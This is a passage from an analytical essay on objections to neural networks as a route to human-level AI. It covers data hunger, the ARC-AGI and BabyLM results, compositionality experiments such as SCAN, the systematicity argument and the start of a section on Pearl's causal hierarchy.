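With ε and δ at 0.05 as before, that is about 277 + 1,015/n meals per patient. A single patient has to record 1,292 meals, ten patients 379 each, and a hundred patients 287 each. Learning a patient's own allergies takes about 277 meals however many patients there are, while the roughly 1,015 meals needed to discover the list are divided among all of them.

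Baxter proves a similar result for neural networks that share their early layers across tasks. With n tasks, the number of examples needed per task grows as a + b/n, where a is the number needed if the right shared layers are already known, and b measures how many kinds of shared layer the learner has to choose between. An earlier Baxter paper, *A Bayesian/Information Theoretic Model of Bias Learning*, showed that a learner can infer the right prior probabilities by sampling many tasks, and that this helps most when it initially knows little about them. There is also some experimental support. Baxter and Bartlett trained a program on 400 Japanese characters to measure how alike two characters are, then used the same measure, unchanged, to learn 2,600 new ones.

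These guarantees are very loose. At ε = δ = 0.05, Baxter's main theorem requires over 500,000 tasks before it guarantees anything about a new one, so it is better evidence that the method can work than of how much data it takes. The guarantee also covers only an average, so some new tasks may go badly. The biggest limitation is that new tasks must come from the same environment as the old ones. A doctor who drew up the list from patients in Norway has no guarantee that it will work in Thailand. Much of what Marcus and others complain about is transfer to situations that differ from those in training, which Baxter's theorem doesn't cover.

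Innate knowledge and transfer are alternative ways to reduce the amount of training data a system needs. A chess program whose programmers wrote in all its rules of thumb needs no training games, but it transfers nothing to other tasks. A pretrained language model starts with very little built-in knowledge, yet what it learns from text about one subject helps with many others. Because a system can have either without the other, neither the objection about innate knowledge nor the one about transfer is a special case of the other.

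### Children and language models

Children hear between 100,000 and a million words a month, and at most 30 to 40 million by the age of three, according to *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026). Even open-source language models routinely train on trillions of words. One trillion words is at least 25,000 times as many as a three-year-old has heard.

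Even weak language models train on far more words than a child hears. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) examines Pythia-160m, a small model with about 160 million weights. After training on roughly 230 billion words, it could pick the grammatical sentence out of a pair 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. That is about 2,300 times as many words as a child has heard by age 13, which is roughly 100 million. Children also see and touch what people are talking about, and they can ask questions, so word counts understate the information available to them. *Baby Scale* (2026) lists model design, training methods and the kind of training data as likely causes of the gap.

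The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, tests how much of the gap engineers can close. Its standard tracks allow at most 10 million or 100 million words of text and ten passes through it. They don't limit computing power, as *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes. On the competition's tests, the winners of the first round outperformed models trained on trillions of words. In 2025, many teams tried ordering the text to help the model learn, but changing the network's design or training method worked better. According to *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (2025), differences in computing power did not fully explain the scores.

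Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain (2025) looked inside models from the 2024 round and found that they had learned a wide range of grammatical constructions, including hard ones. Models of this size still only partly learn how a question word such as "what" relates to the missing object later in the sentence, and they often fail to extend the pattern to new constructions. The competition also tests only a small part of what a 13-year-old knows. Even so, the results show that neural networks can learn much of a language's grammar from about as many words as a child hears. The trillions of words used to train large models mostly add other abilities, such as factual knowledge and skill at many different tasks.

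Children also seem to get better at learning as they get older. Frank modelled parents' reports of which words 1,841 children could say in English, Norwegian and Japanese. In the best-fitting model, the odds that a child says a particular word rise in proportion to age raised to a power, κ. If every word a child heard counted equally, κ would be 1. Frank's estimates ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. If a child has a 0.1% chance of saying a word at 12 months, the chance at 24 months is 0.2% with κ = 1, but about 61% with κ = 10.6. When Frank trained small language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, their κ stayed around 1.

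One possible explanation is that children use the words they know to work out new ones. This would be Baxter's process within a single childhood, and data hunger would then result from poor transfer. Another is that memory and processing speed improve as the brain matures, which would make part of the advantage innate. Frank's evidence consists of statistical fits and can't separate the two explanations. The language models were also small and learned only by predicting words. Larger models do learn to pick up new words and tasks from a few examples in the prompt, though typically after training on far more words than any child hears.

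### Whether evolution counts as data

A common reply to these comparisons is that children don't start from scratch, because evolution shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years. On this view, perhaps pretraining corresponds to evolution and childhood combined, and the machines are less wasteful with data than the comparisons suggest.

The size of the genome limits how strong this reply can be. Human DNA has about 3 billion base pairs, each one of four letters, so it can hold at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. GPT-3's weights fill 350 gigabytes at 16 bits each, nearly 500 times as much. Whatever knowledge we inherit through our genes has to fit into those 750 megabytes, along with the instructions for building the body. A baby can't inherit nearly as much information as a pretrained model contains, and certainly not English vocabulary.

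But a little knowledge can replace a lot of data. In the doctor's case, 80 bits of knowledge replaced the data from 1,109 meals. A few megabytes of DNA could describe a very good learning procedure, and evolution may have needed an enormous number of trials to find it. If so, evolution determined the set of hypotheses that a child searches, while pretraining has to both determine the set and search it.

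Whether to count evolution as part of human learning depends on the purpose of the comparison. It should count if the purpose is to judge whether human learning or AI training makes better use of experience. It matters much less for forecasting whether developers will have enough data, because they have to supply the missing knowledge whether or not people inherited it.

### Chollet's measure of intelligence

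The computer scientist François Chollet built this trade-off into a definition of intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). A chess program can beat every human player because its designers gave it good rules or because it played millions of games, and in neither case does its skill show that it could learn anything else. Chollet therefore proposed to measure how efficiently a system acquires skills. Leaving out the averaging over tasks and over ways of training, the formula is

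intelligence = skill × GD / (P + E)

Chollet defines the last three terms using the shortest program that solves the task. P, for priors, is the fraction of that program's information the system had at the start. E, for experience, is the relevant information in the training that was new to the system. GD, for generalisation difficulty, is the fraction of the solution missing from the shortest program that does well on the training examples. It is higher when the test calls for something the training did not.

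For example, suppose two systems become equally skilled at a task with a GD of 0.6. The first began with 10% of the solution and received another 30% in training, so its score is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times its skill. The second began with 60% and also received 30%, so its score is 0.6/0.9, about 0.67 times its skill. Chollet adds P and E together, so built-in knowledge and data are interchangeable in his measure, much as they are in the learning bound.

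Nobody can calculate these numbers in practice, because no general procedure can find the shortest program for a task. Chollet's measure also differs from a test of human-level performance, since a system that could do every job people do would score poorly if it had needed vast amounts of relevant data to reach that level. A low score is therefore not in itself a reason to think that current methods will fall short of human-level AI.

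### The ARC-AGI tests

Instead of calculating P and E, Chollet designed a test that keeps both low. ARC-AGI-1, released with the 2019 paper, consists of puzzles on colored grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after a transformation, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles rely only on "core knowledge" that people have from early childhood, such as the idea of an object and basic geometry, and every puzzle has a different rule. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, describes their design and history.

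The first competition, in 2020, drew 913 teams, and the winner solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by trying out huge numbers of short programs. In 2024, the best entry reached 53.5% with test-time training, which adjusts a network's weights using the examples in the puzzle it is trying to solve. Language models that wrote out their reasoning then made rapid progress, while models that answered directly still did poorly in March 2026. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same format with harder rules. People take about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 seconds in the original, and the foundation tested more than 400 untrained participants to check that people could solve every puzzle. The 2025 competition's winning entry scored 24%.

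High scores on these tests can come from practice. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times. The foundation suspects that something like this happened, perhaps unintentionally. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it presented the puzzles as grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or colors, yet the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches the test's color code. By Chollet's measure, training on ARC-like puzzles raises P, so the same score indicates less intelligence.

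Moderate success on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles doesn't seem to require human-like innate knowledge or pretraining on the internet. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, mvakde describes a small network that trained from scratch for an hour and a half on one graphics card. It solved 44% of the public evaluation puzzles, though only 7% of those in ARC-AGI-2.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaced the puzzles with video games that come without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors, can press a few keys or click on a cell, and has to discover the rules and the goal. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs joined together. There are 25 public games and, according to *Schema*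 (2026), 55 hidden games for official testing and another 55 for the competition.

The score depends on how many actions the player takes, because each action in these games gives the player more experience. About 500 members of the public set the human baseline, which for each level is the median number of actions among those who finished it. The penalty for exceeding the baseline is quadratic, so a system that takes twice as many actions gets a quarter of the credit for that level. In March 2026, the leading AI systems scored below 1%.

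OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then reached 99.9%, as ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The setup used for that score preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses it when it gets too long. In ARC Prize's standard setup, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and its best score was 62.7%. The table shows how both scores vary with Astra's reasoning setting.

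| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Setup that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model and the games are the same in both columns, so most of the failures in the standard setup must come from losing track of what Astra had already worked out. With its reasoning preserved and its effort set to maximum, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient even after AI systems learned to win the games. Astra also wrote itself compact symbolic notes on the rules of each game.

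The baseline leaves out people who gave up on a level, so if anything it overstates how well people played. But it counts only moves, not the thinking behind them. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, about $340 a game, while the human players received about $13 per game attempted, plus a $5 bonus for each one completed. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize does not regard Astra as human-level AI.

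### Efficient learning after expensive pretraining

Critics can mean two things by data hunger. One is that a system needs too many examples of each new task. Astra's results are strong evidence against this for short games with clear rules, where it needed about half as much experience as people did. The evidence is somewhat weaker because Astra may have trained on similar games. The hidden games differ from the public ones, but a developer could generate thousands of games in the same format to train on.

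The other complaint is about the total amount of data, and Astra's efficiency doesn't answer it. Astra's pretraining almost certainly used trillions of words, whereas a person who learned a new game in the same number of moves would have heard perhaps a few hundred million in their lifetime. In Baxter's terms, Astra had already used the data needed to find the right set of hypotheses, and the test measured only how much more it needed after that.

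The total amount of data a model needs is an obstacle to human-level AI only if it exceeds what developers can get. Developers pay for pretraining once, and every copy benefits. The total could still be decisive if the world's supply of useful data runs out first, or in fields where little data exists. *ARC-AGI-3* argued that reasoning models work well only in fields that their pretraining covers broadly and where a computer can check the answers, and that human reasoning has no such limits. Astra's success in unfamiliar games makes the first restriction look less strict than it did in the spring of 2026. It doesn't test the second, because games make it clear when the player has won.

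Astra also counts against Marcus's suggestion that data hunger is an extension of the failure to generalise beyond the training examples. If the hidden games lie beyond what Astra trained on, it generalises well but still needed a huge amount of data to do so. The BabyLM models, by contrast, need little data but often fail to extend what they learn to new constructions. So only the first complaint, about examples per task, reduces to a lack of prior knowledge. The total amount of data is a separate problem, since a system can acquire excellent prior knowledge very inefficiently.

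### Knowledge that more data cannot supply

In the stronger AI Impacts version of the innate-knowledge objection, nobody can at present instil the necessary knowledge by training, whatever resources they use. Under the weighted bound, a learner that gives the truth a weight of only 1 in 2^1000 can still learn it, but needs about 13,900 examples at ε = δ = 0.05. If the weight is zero, no number of examples is enough, just as a doctor who has left sesame off the list of possible allergens will never diagnose a sesame allergy, however many meals the patient reports. Baxter makes the same point about a learner whose set of hypotheses contains no good answer: it "cannot learn", however much data it receives.

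Data can also fail because of what it leaves out. If every meal in the diary that contains sesame also contains peanuts, the diary can't show which one causes the reaction, and a longer diary of the same kind won't help. Both answers perfectly predict the patient's reactions to the usual meals, so the bound counts both as correct. They differ only when the patient eats sesame without peanuts. To identify the cause before that happens, the doctor would need a different kind of evidence, such as a skin test, or prior knowledge about allergies.

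The evidence now favors the view that training can supply some of the knowledge that people may be born with. Grammar was long a leading candidate for innate knowledge, but Rozner and colleagues found that networks can learn many grammatical constructions from text containing about as many words as a child encounters. The games in ARC-AGI-3 depend on understanding that objects persist, fall and bounce, and that some pursue goals. Astra evidently learned enough of this in pretraining to beat most of the human players.

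In both cases, the models learned from text produced by people with innate knowledge, so they may have picked up secondhand what evolution gave us. That is still learning, and it is enough to refute the claim that training cannot instil such knowledge. But the two cases generalise only to knowledge that leaves traces in what people write or record. Hardly anyone describes how hard to squeeze an egg when picking it up, and collecting more records won't help if they leave that out.

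## Compositionality, symbolic rules and hierarchy

A person who learns a new verb, "to dax", can immediately dax twice, or sing and then dax. Three of the objections on the AI Impacts list concern abilities like this:

- *Compositionality:* combining familiar parts in new ways, as in "dax twice".
- *Symbolic rules:* learning a rule such as "to do X twice, do X and then do X again". X is a variable, so the rule covers verbs the learner has never heard.
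- *Hierarchical structure:* handling nested parts, as in "dax twice, then walk, and do all of that three times".

All three require the learner to handle something missing from its training, so they look like special cases of the general challenge Marcus proposed, which is to generalise beyond the training examples.

### Rare cases and missing cases

A data-efficient learner needs few examples to do well on further examples of the same kind. Coping with distribution shift is a different ability, and a little mathematics shows when more data can make up for the lack of it. Let P(x) be how often situation x occurs in training and Q(x) how often it occurs in use, and let w be the largest value of Q(x)/P(x). Then

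error rate in use ≤ w × error rate on the training distribution

because no mistake counts more than w times as heavily in use as it did in training. Suppose snow makes up 1% of a self-driving car's training miles and 20% of its miles in use, so that w is 20. If the car makes mistakes on 0.1% of miles like those in training, it makes them on at most 2% of miles in use. More training data of the same kind can reduce that further. But if it never snowed in training, w is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. A billion more miles in the desert won't change that.

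Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, gave a very simple example of the second situation. He trained a network with ten inputs, ten hidden units and ten outputs to copy ten-digit binary numbers, and it easily learned to copy all 1,024. He then trained the network only on the even numbers, which all end in 0, and tested it on odd ones. Given a row of 1s, it copied every digit except the last, which it changed to 0. People who saw a five-digit version of the problem expected the last digit to be copied like the rest.

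Back-propagation changes a weight in proportion to the activity of the unit it leads from. The last input was always 0, so the weights leading from it never changed. The last output unit had its own incoming weights, and it learned to give 0 because the right answer for it was always 0. What the other nine output units learned about copying did not affect those weights. Marcus got the same result when he varied the number of hidden units and layers and the learning rate.

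Marcus concedes that the network's answer is reasonable. The even numbers fit both the rule "copy every digit" and the rule "copy the first nine digits and write 0", and no quantity of even numbers would show which is right. People prefer the first rule because they expect rules to be uniform, and that expectation is prior knowledge. The objection about symbolic rules overlaps here with the one about innate knowledge.

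The missing knowledge can be modest, though. If a network used the same weights for every digit, it would learn to copy a 1 from the nine places where 1s occur and would then copy it in the tenth too. Marcus limits the argument to networks that train each weight independently. Transformers, the networks behind most large language models, reuse the same weights at every position in a text. They also break an unfamiliar name into familiar tokens, whereas Marcus's language experiments gave each word its own unit, so a new word had untrained weights. One could call the reuse of weights a concession to Marcus, since it builds in the assumption that an operation works the same way everywhere, but that assumption is much weaker than built-in rules of grammar.

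### The systematicity argument

Ten years earlier, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn had argued that the mind cannot be a neural network of the kind then popular. The argument of Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, has five steps:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
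2. This is no coincidence, so a theory of the mind must explain it.
3. The best explanation is that the two thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements, and that thinking depends on the arrangement.
4. Representations in neural networks have no such arrangement. A network might have one unit for "John as lover" and another for "John as loved", as unrelated to each other as either is to "has a handle".
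5. The mind is therefore not a neural network, at least at the level where its states represent the world.

They compare the alternative to learning a language from a phrase book. A tourist can memorize "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, which never happens with native speakers.

Researchers already disagreed about how much structure of this kind human thought has. In 1986, David Rumelhart and James McClelland, two leading advocates of neural networks, had pointed out that people can hardly follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", which has clauses nested only two deep. Fodor and Pylyshyn blamed limited memory, since everyone can follow the nursery rhyme about the house that Jack built, in which each clause depends on the one before. Their explanation seems right as psychology. For AI, people's trouble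 with the sentence also shows that a machine needs to handle only a little nesting to match an unaided person.

Some replies to the argument deny the fourth step. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky showed how a network could combine parts without giving each combination its own unit. Let John be the pair of numbers (0.6, 0.8) and the girl (0.8, −0.6), and use the same two pairs for the roles of lover and loved, respectively. Multiplying each number for a person by each number for that person's role gives a grid of four numbers, and adding the two people's grids gives the whole thought. For "the girl loves John", the rows of the grid are (0.96, 0.28) and (0.28, −0.96). The network can find the lover by multiplying each row by the pair for "lover" and adding up, which gives 0.96 × 0.6 + 0.28 × 0.8 = 0.8 and 0.28 × 0.6 − 0.96 × 0.8 = −0.6. This is the pair for the girl, so the network can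 recover her from the grid even though no single number in it stands for her.

Fodor and Pylyshyn could accept such a network, because they have no objection in principle to neural networks that implement a symbol system, as the circuits of an ordinary computer do. To show that a neural network can't reach human-level intelligence, their argument would need the further premise that training can't produce the required structure. Marcus tried to supply such a premise in his 1998 paper, where he accepted that networks could represent rules such as copying but argued that they could not learn them.

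### What the SCAN experiments found

Researchers can test whether training produces the structure. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, invented SCAN, a small language with 13 words and 20,910 commands, such as "jump opposite left and walk thrice". The learner must translate each command into a series of actions. They trained recurrent networks, which read and write one item at a time, and withheld different kinds of command for testing.

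| Commands withheld from training | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands needing 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8% |
| Every combination containing "turn left" | 90.3% |
| Every combination containing "jump" | 1.2% |

The networks needed little data when the test commands resembled the training ones. One network, trained on only 4% of the commands (about 840), got 93% of the others right. The same kind of network failed almost completely on "jump twice" after learning "jump", "run" and "run twice". So a learner that needs little data within a distribution can still fail outside it. "Turn left" was easier because its action is also part of commands such as "walk left", which the network saw in training.

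Lake and Baroni examined a network's internal representations to find out why it failed on "jump". The representation of "run" was close to that of "look", with a similarity of 0.73, where 1 means the two point in the same direction. The nearest command to "jump" had a similarity of 0.15. The network had not grouped "jump" with the other actions, and the training data arguably gave it no basis for doing so. This is the copying problem again, and it is one reason to agree with *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation. Accuracy on the remaining "jump" combinations rose to 38% when Lake and Baroni added 8 of them to the training data, 78% with 16 and 88% with 32.

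The failure on long commands is harder to excuse, since the network had seen every word in many combinations. It failed partly because it stopped too early, but even when the experimenters supplied the correct output length, the best network reached only 60% accuracy. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) tested new arrangements of well-practised words, such as "jump around right", and found considerable generalisation but no sign of a general rule.

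Changes to network design improved performance. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that convolutional networks, which reuse weights across positions, did better than recurrent ones but made errors that followed no pattern. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) reports that a network that processed syntax and meaning separately also did much better.

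*Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) changed the training instead. It trained an ordinary transformer on a long series of small tasks in which the same words changed meaning from task to task. Each task supplied some examples and then asked for new combinations, so the network couldn't rely on memorized meanings and had to learn how to work them out and combine them. It then made errors on fewer than 1% of SCAN's "jump" commands. In a separate test with nonsense words, 25 people saw 14 examples and gave the answers that the rules required about 81% of the time, compared with about 82% for the network.

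The network still failed on commands that needed longer action sequences than those in training. It had solved the problem of new combinations, so handling longer sequences is not a special case of that problem. This matters for hierarchy because deeper nesting usually means longer sequences. However, SCAN does not have unlimited nesting, so it could not fully test the hierarchy objection.

Longer commands had already stopped being an obstacle for large language models. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Denny Zhou and colleagues had an OpenAI model break each command into shorter ones and translate them in order. With 14 worked examples and no change to its weights, the model got at least 99% of SCAN's long commands right. It may have seen SCAN in pretraining, and the examples showed it how to break commands down. Even so, by then SCAN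 was evidence about small networks trained from scratch on a toy language and no longer about the limits of current methods.

### Eight thousand commands from sixty words

Lake and Baroni suspected that neural networks need so much data partly because they are poor at compositionality. In a language where every command combines one of 20 verbs, one of 20 objects and one of 20 adverbs, 60 words make 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 commands. A learner that treats every command as a separate fact needs about 24,000 random examples to see 95% of them. If it knows how the words combine, and can tell which word describes which feature of the action, it only has to see each word once, which takes about 90 random examples or 20 well-chosen ones.

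The difference is much larger for longer sentences. With ten positions instead of three, there are 200 parts and about 10 trillion sentences, more than GPT-3's training text could contain. A system that handles most of those sentences correctly must be using their structure somehow.

Lake and Baroni found signs of the same problem in machine translation. They trained a network to translate from English to French and included "I am daxy" 1,000 times in the training data. The network then correctly translated only one of eight simple variations such as "you are daxy". It got all eight right for "tired", which had occurred in 80 different constructions.

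But poor compositionality is only one of several causes of data hunger. Even a perfectly compositional system would still need to be given the 60 meanings. As Fodor and Pylyshyn point out, learning vocabulary really is like learning a phrase book, since knowing the word "cat" does not help someone learn "deciduous conifer". Data efficiency also does not guarantee compositionality, as the SCAN networks showed.

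### Whether scale is enough

If networks can learn compositional structure from the right data, perhaps large networks trained on a lot of data learn it without special help. *-CFQ* (2020) tested this on the task of translating questions into database queries. New combinations remained difficult at every training set size, but more data kept helping.

*Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) is more positive. It found that standard networks trained on families of tasks built from shared parts could handle new combinations of those parts when the network and training set were made larger, provided the training tasks covered enough of the range of possible tasks. Where this worked, a weighted sum of the network's internal activity could be used to identify which parts a task contained, so the network had acquired something like the structure that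 Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded.

*COGITAO* (2025) tested models with 1 million, 5 million and 25 million weights on visual puzzles, and the larger ones were no better at new combinations. But each model had the same 100,000 training examples, so the experiments varied only the size of the network. Even the largest model had only about a seven-thousandth as many weights as GPT-3.

The variety of training data seems to matter more than the amount. Uselis and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* that image models improved when they saw more combinations of concepts, but that more images of the same combinations helped little. They also proved that if a network represents each concept as a separate component and adds the components together, it can generalise perfectly from a few combinations to the rest. Two widely used pretrained image models,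 DINO and CLIP, only partly had this structure.

*Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) provides similar evidence from a simulated robot that practised a third of the possible commands and was tested on the rest. It succeeded on 85.1% of the unpractised commands when the vocabulary had 6 verbs, 6 adjectives and 5 nouns, but on only 29% when it had 4 verbs, 4 adjectives and 3 nouns. The robot also practised more commands with the larger vocabulary (60 instead of 16), so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from variety.

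These results fit the bound on distribution shift. Broad training data includes at least a few examples of many cases that narrower data would miss. Pretraining on much of the internet provides this breadth, which helps explain why large language models recombine words so much better than the SCAN networks did. Because the models rely on this breadth, they can still fail on kinds of case that the data covers poorly.

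### "The Illusion of Thinking"

By 2025 the dispute had moved on to reasoning models, language models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested several of them on puzzles that can be made harder without changing the rules. In one puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The solution is hierarchical. To move n discs, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest to the target peg, then moves the n − 1 back on top of it. Each extra disc doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n discs take 2^n − 1 moves, or 31 for five discs, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

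Every model did well on small puzzles and scored close to zero beyond a certain size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five discs but began to fail at around eight. As puzzles approached the size at which a model failed, the model wrote less reasoning, even though it was well below its length limit. Putting the solution method in the prompt made no difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models do not develop reasoning that generalises.

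Critics blamed the tests. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose acknowledgments credit the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing, attributed the failures to limits on output length and to puzzles that had no solution. In one of the Apple puzzles, pairs of people must cross a river under restrictions on who may be left with whom. This puzzle is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three.

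The limit on output can explain failures only on the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles. If a move takes about ten tokens to write down, eight discs need fewer than 3,000 tokens and twelve need 41,000, both within the models' limit of 64,000. Thirteen discs need 82,000. Occasional mistakes can explain more of the failures. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time will solve the puzzle on 97% of attempts with five discs, 77% with eight, 36% with ten and less than 2% with twelve. The score falls this far even though the model follows the rule equally well at every size. Most people would do worse, and a sensible person would write a short program to print the moves.

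Neither explanation accounts for the failures on small river puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, but it failed to take three pairs across the river, typically going wrong after about four moves in a puzzle that needs only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger river puzzles are scarce on the web and so seldom appeared in the models' training data. This is the paper's most damaging result, because it suggests that success depended more on familiarity than on how much reasoning a puzzle required.

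Samiei, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Reasoning to Learning*, separate three kinds of shift that these tests conflate: new combinations, longer inputs or outputs, and solutions that take more steps of reasoning. Length and difficulty differ, since a long row of identical letters is easy to process, while a two-line logic puzzle may be very hard. They argue that training data alone can never solve the third kind, because there is always a problem that takes more steps than any in the training set. That is true, but people have limits too. A machine could reach human level without being able to reason for arbitrarily long, so the argument needs evidence that machines fail after fewer steps of reasoning than people do.

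The thresholds in the Apple paper apply to models from early 2025. In 2026, GPT-6 Astra won nearly all the games in ARC-AGI-3, where each game's later levels build on earlier ones. A model that got lost after a few unfamiliar moves could not have done that. Models probably still do better on the kinds of problem their training covered well.

### Poor generalisation as the central problem

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence, gave the broadest version of the diagnosis in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said the most fundamental problem with AI models is that they "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who becomes one of the best competitive programmers after 10,000 hours of practice, but will probably have a less successful career than a talented student who practised for 100 hours. He said the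 problem includes both the amount of data that models need and the difficulty of teaching them what we want.

If what Sutskever calls "generalisation" covers all of that, it is too broad to be one problem, because a system can have one part of it without another. The SCAN networks learned from few examples but couldn't use a new verb in combinations. Lake and Baroni's 2023 network could use the new verb but couldn't produce longer sequences. Astra learned new games in fewer moves than people, but after pretraining on vastly more text than people read.

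Solving the problem for every possible shift is not a coherent goal, because the no-free-lunch theorems imply that any assumption that helps a learner in some worlds will mislead it in others. The people who expected the last digit in Marcus's example to be copied would have been wrong if the true rule had been to write 0. To be usable, the challenge has to specify the shifts, such as "new combinations of parts that each occurred in training" or "changes that people cope with easily".

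Sutskever's idea suggests that these failures have a common cause. People learn mathematics and programming well, although evolution can hardly have prepared them for either, and Sutskever takes this as a sign that they have a better general method of learning. If so, giving a machine that method should improve its data efficiency, recombination and long chains of reasoning together. Nobody has yet found a change to training that does this. The remedies found so far, such as the one in the 2023 result, each address a single failure.

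The three objections on the AI Impacts list mostly describe failures under distribution shift, but some of the evidence and theory behind them does not fit that description. In the SCAN experiments, the oldest and simplest type of recurrent network scored below 1.5% on the random split and did just as badly on its own training examples. It never learned the structure, so distribution shift does not explain its failure. Fodor and Pylyshyn's theory of the mind is not a claim about performance, so no test score could refute it.

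### Astra's symbolic notes

ARC Prize regards the notes that Astra kept on each game as a compact symbolic model of how the game worked. Astra wrote the game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking its position and planning moves. In one game its notes included "L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1", which recorded the level, the direction of a hub and the length of a mechanism. Earlier models had done nothing as effective. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays of games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found that the models often understood the local effect of an action but formed a false picture of the game as a whole.

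In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that an OpenAI product creates and manipulates symbolic models, which Marcus had campaigned for over nearly a decade, often against hostility. Marcus also warned that nobody outside OpenAI knows how robust the ability is or much about how Astra works, and predicted that Astra would struggle with open-ended real-world tasks. A footnote describes the whole assessment as "VERY tentative".

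Whether Astra vindicates Marcus depends on which premise of the objection we mean. Astra's notes give a little support to the necessity premise, that human-level AI needs symbolic rules, because Astra did far better than its predecessors. But Astra also differs from those models in other ways, and it did much worse when it had only its notes, so the notes must have left out a good deal that it needed. A better test would be to make Astra keep its notes in ordinary prose and see whether it plays worse.

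The other premise is that current methods cannot produce such rules, and Astra is evidence against it. Unless OpenAI built in a symbolic component that it hasn't disclosed, a trained network learned to invent symbols for a game it had never seen and to reason with them. It would then be a network that implements a symbol system, which Fodor and Pylyshyn were willing to accept. Even if Marcus is right that intelligence needs symbols, the objection would fail because training can supply them.

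## Causal models and common sense

Marcus blames AI systems' failures in new situations on poor generalisation. Pearl blames them on a lack of causal models, because the systems learn which things occur together but not what causes what. If Pearl is right, the generalisation objection is a special case of the causal objection, though the reverse is also possible.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

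Pearl sorts questions into three levels:

- *Association:* what seeing one thing suggests about another. A shop's records can show that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. The symbol is P(y | x), the probability of y among the cases where x occurs.
- *Intervention:* what happens if someone makes a change, such as doubling a price. The symbol is P(y | do(x)), the probability of y when someone forces x to happen.
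- *Counterfactual:* what would have happened if something had been different, such as whether a headache would have gone away without the aspirin.

An example with two lights shows why association and intervention differ. Lights X and Y are both on half the time and both off the other half. In one model, a coin toss determines whether X is on, and X switches Y on. In the other, a hidden coin toss controls both lights, and X has no effect on Y.

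| | X switches Y on | A hidden coin controls both |
|---|---|---|
| Both on | 50% of the time | 50% of the time |
| Both off | 50% of the time | 50% of the time |
| P(Y on, given that X is on) | 1 | 1 |
| P(Y on, if someone forces X on) | 1 | 0.5 |

No amount of watching the lights can show which model is right, but turning X on by hand a few times probably will.

Pearl argued in 2018 that machine learning was stuck at learning associations. In his view, a better objective function doesn't help if the system still only optimises some property of the observed data. Yet people routinely ask what would happen if they did something new, such as banning cigarettes, and Pearl thinks human-level AI must be able to answer such questions.

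### The causal hierarchy theorem

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) proved that the example of the lights is typical. The theorem covers systems with finitely many variables, each with finitely many values, in which no variable causes itself, directly or indirectly. For almost all such systems, complete information at one level leaves some questions at higher levels unanswered. "Almost all" means that a system picked at random from any smooth probability distribution has zero chance of being an exception.

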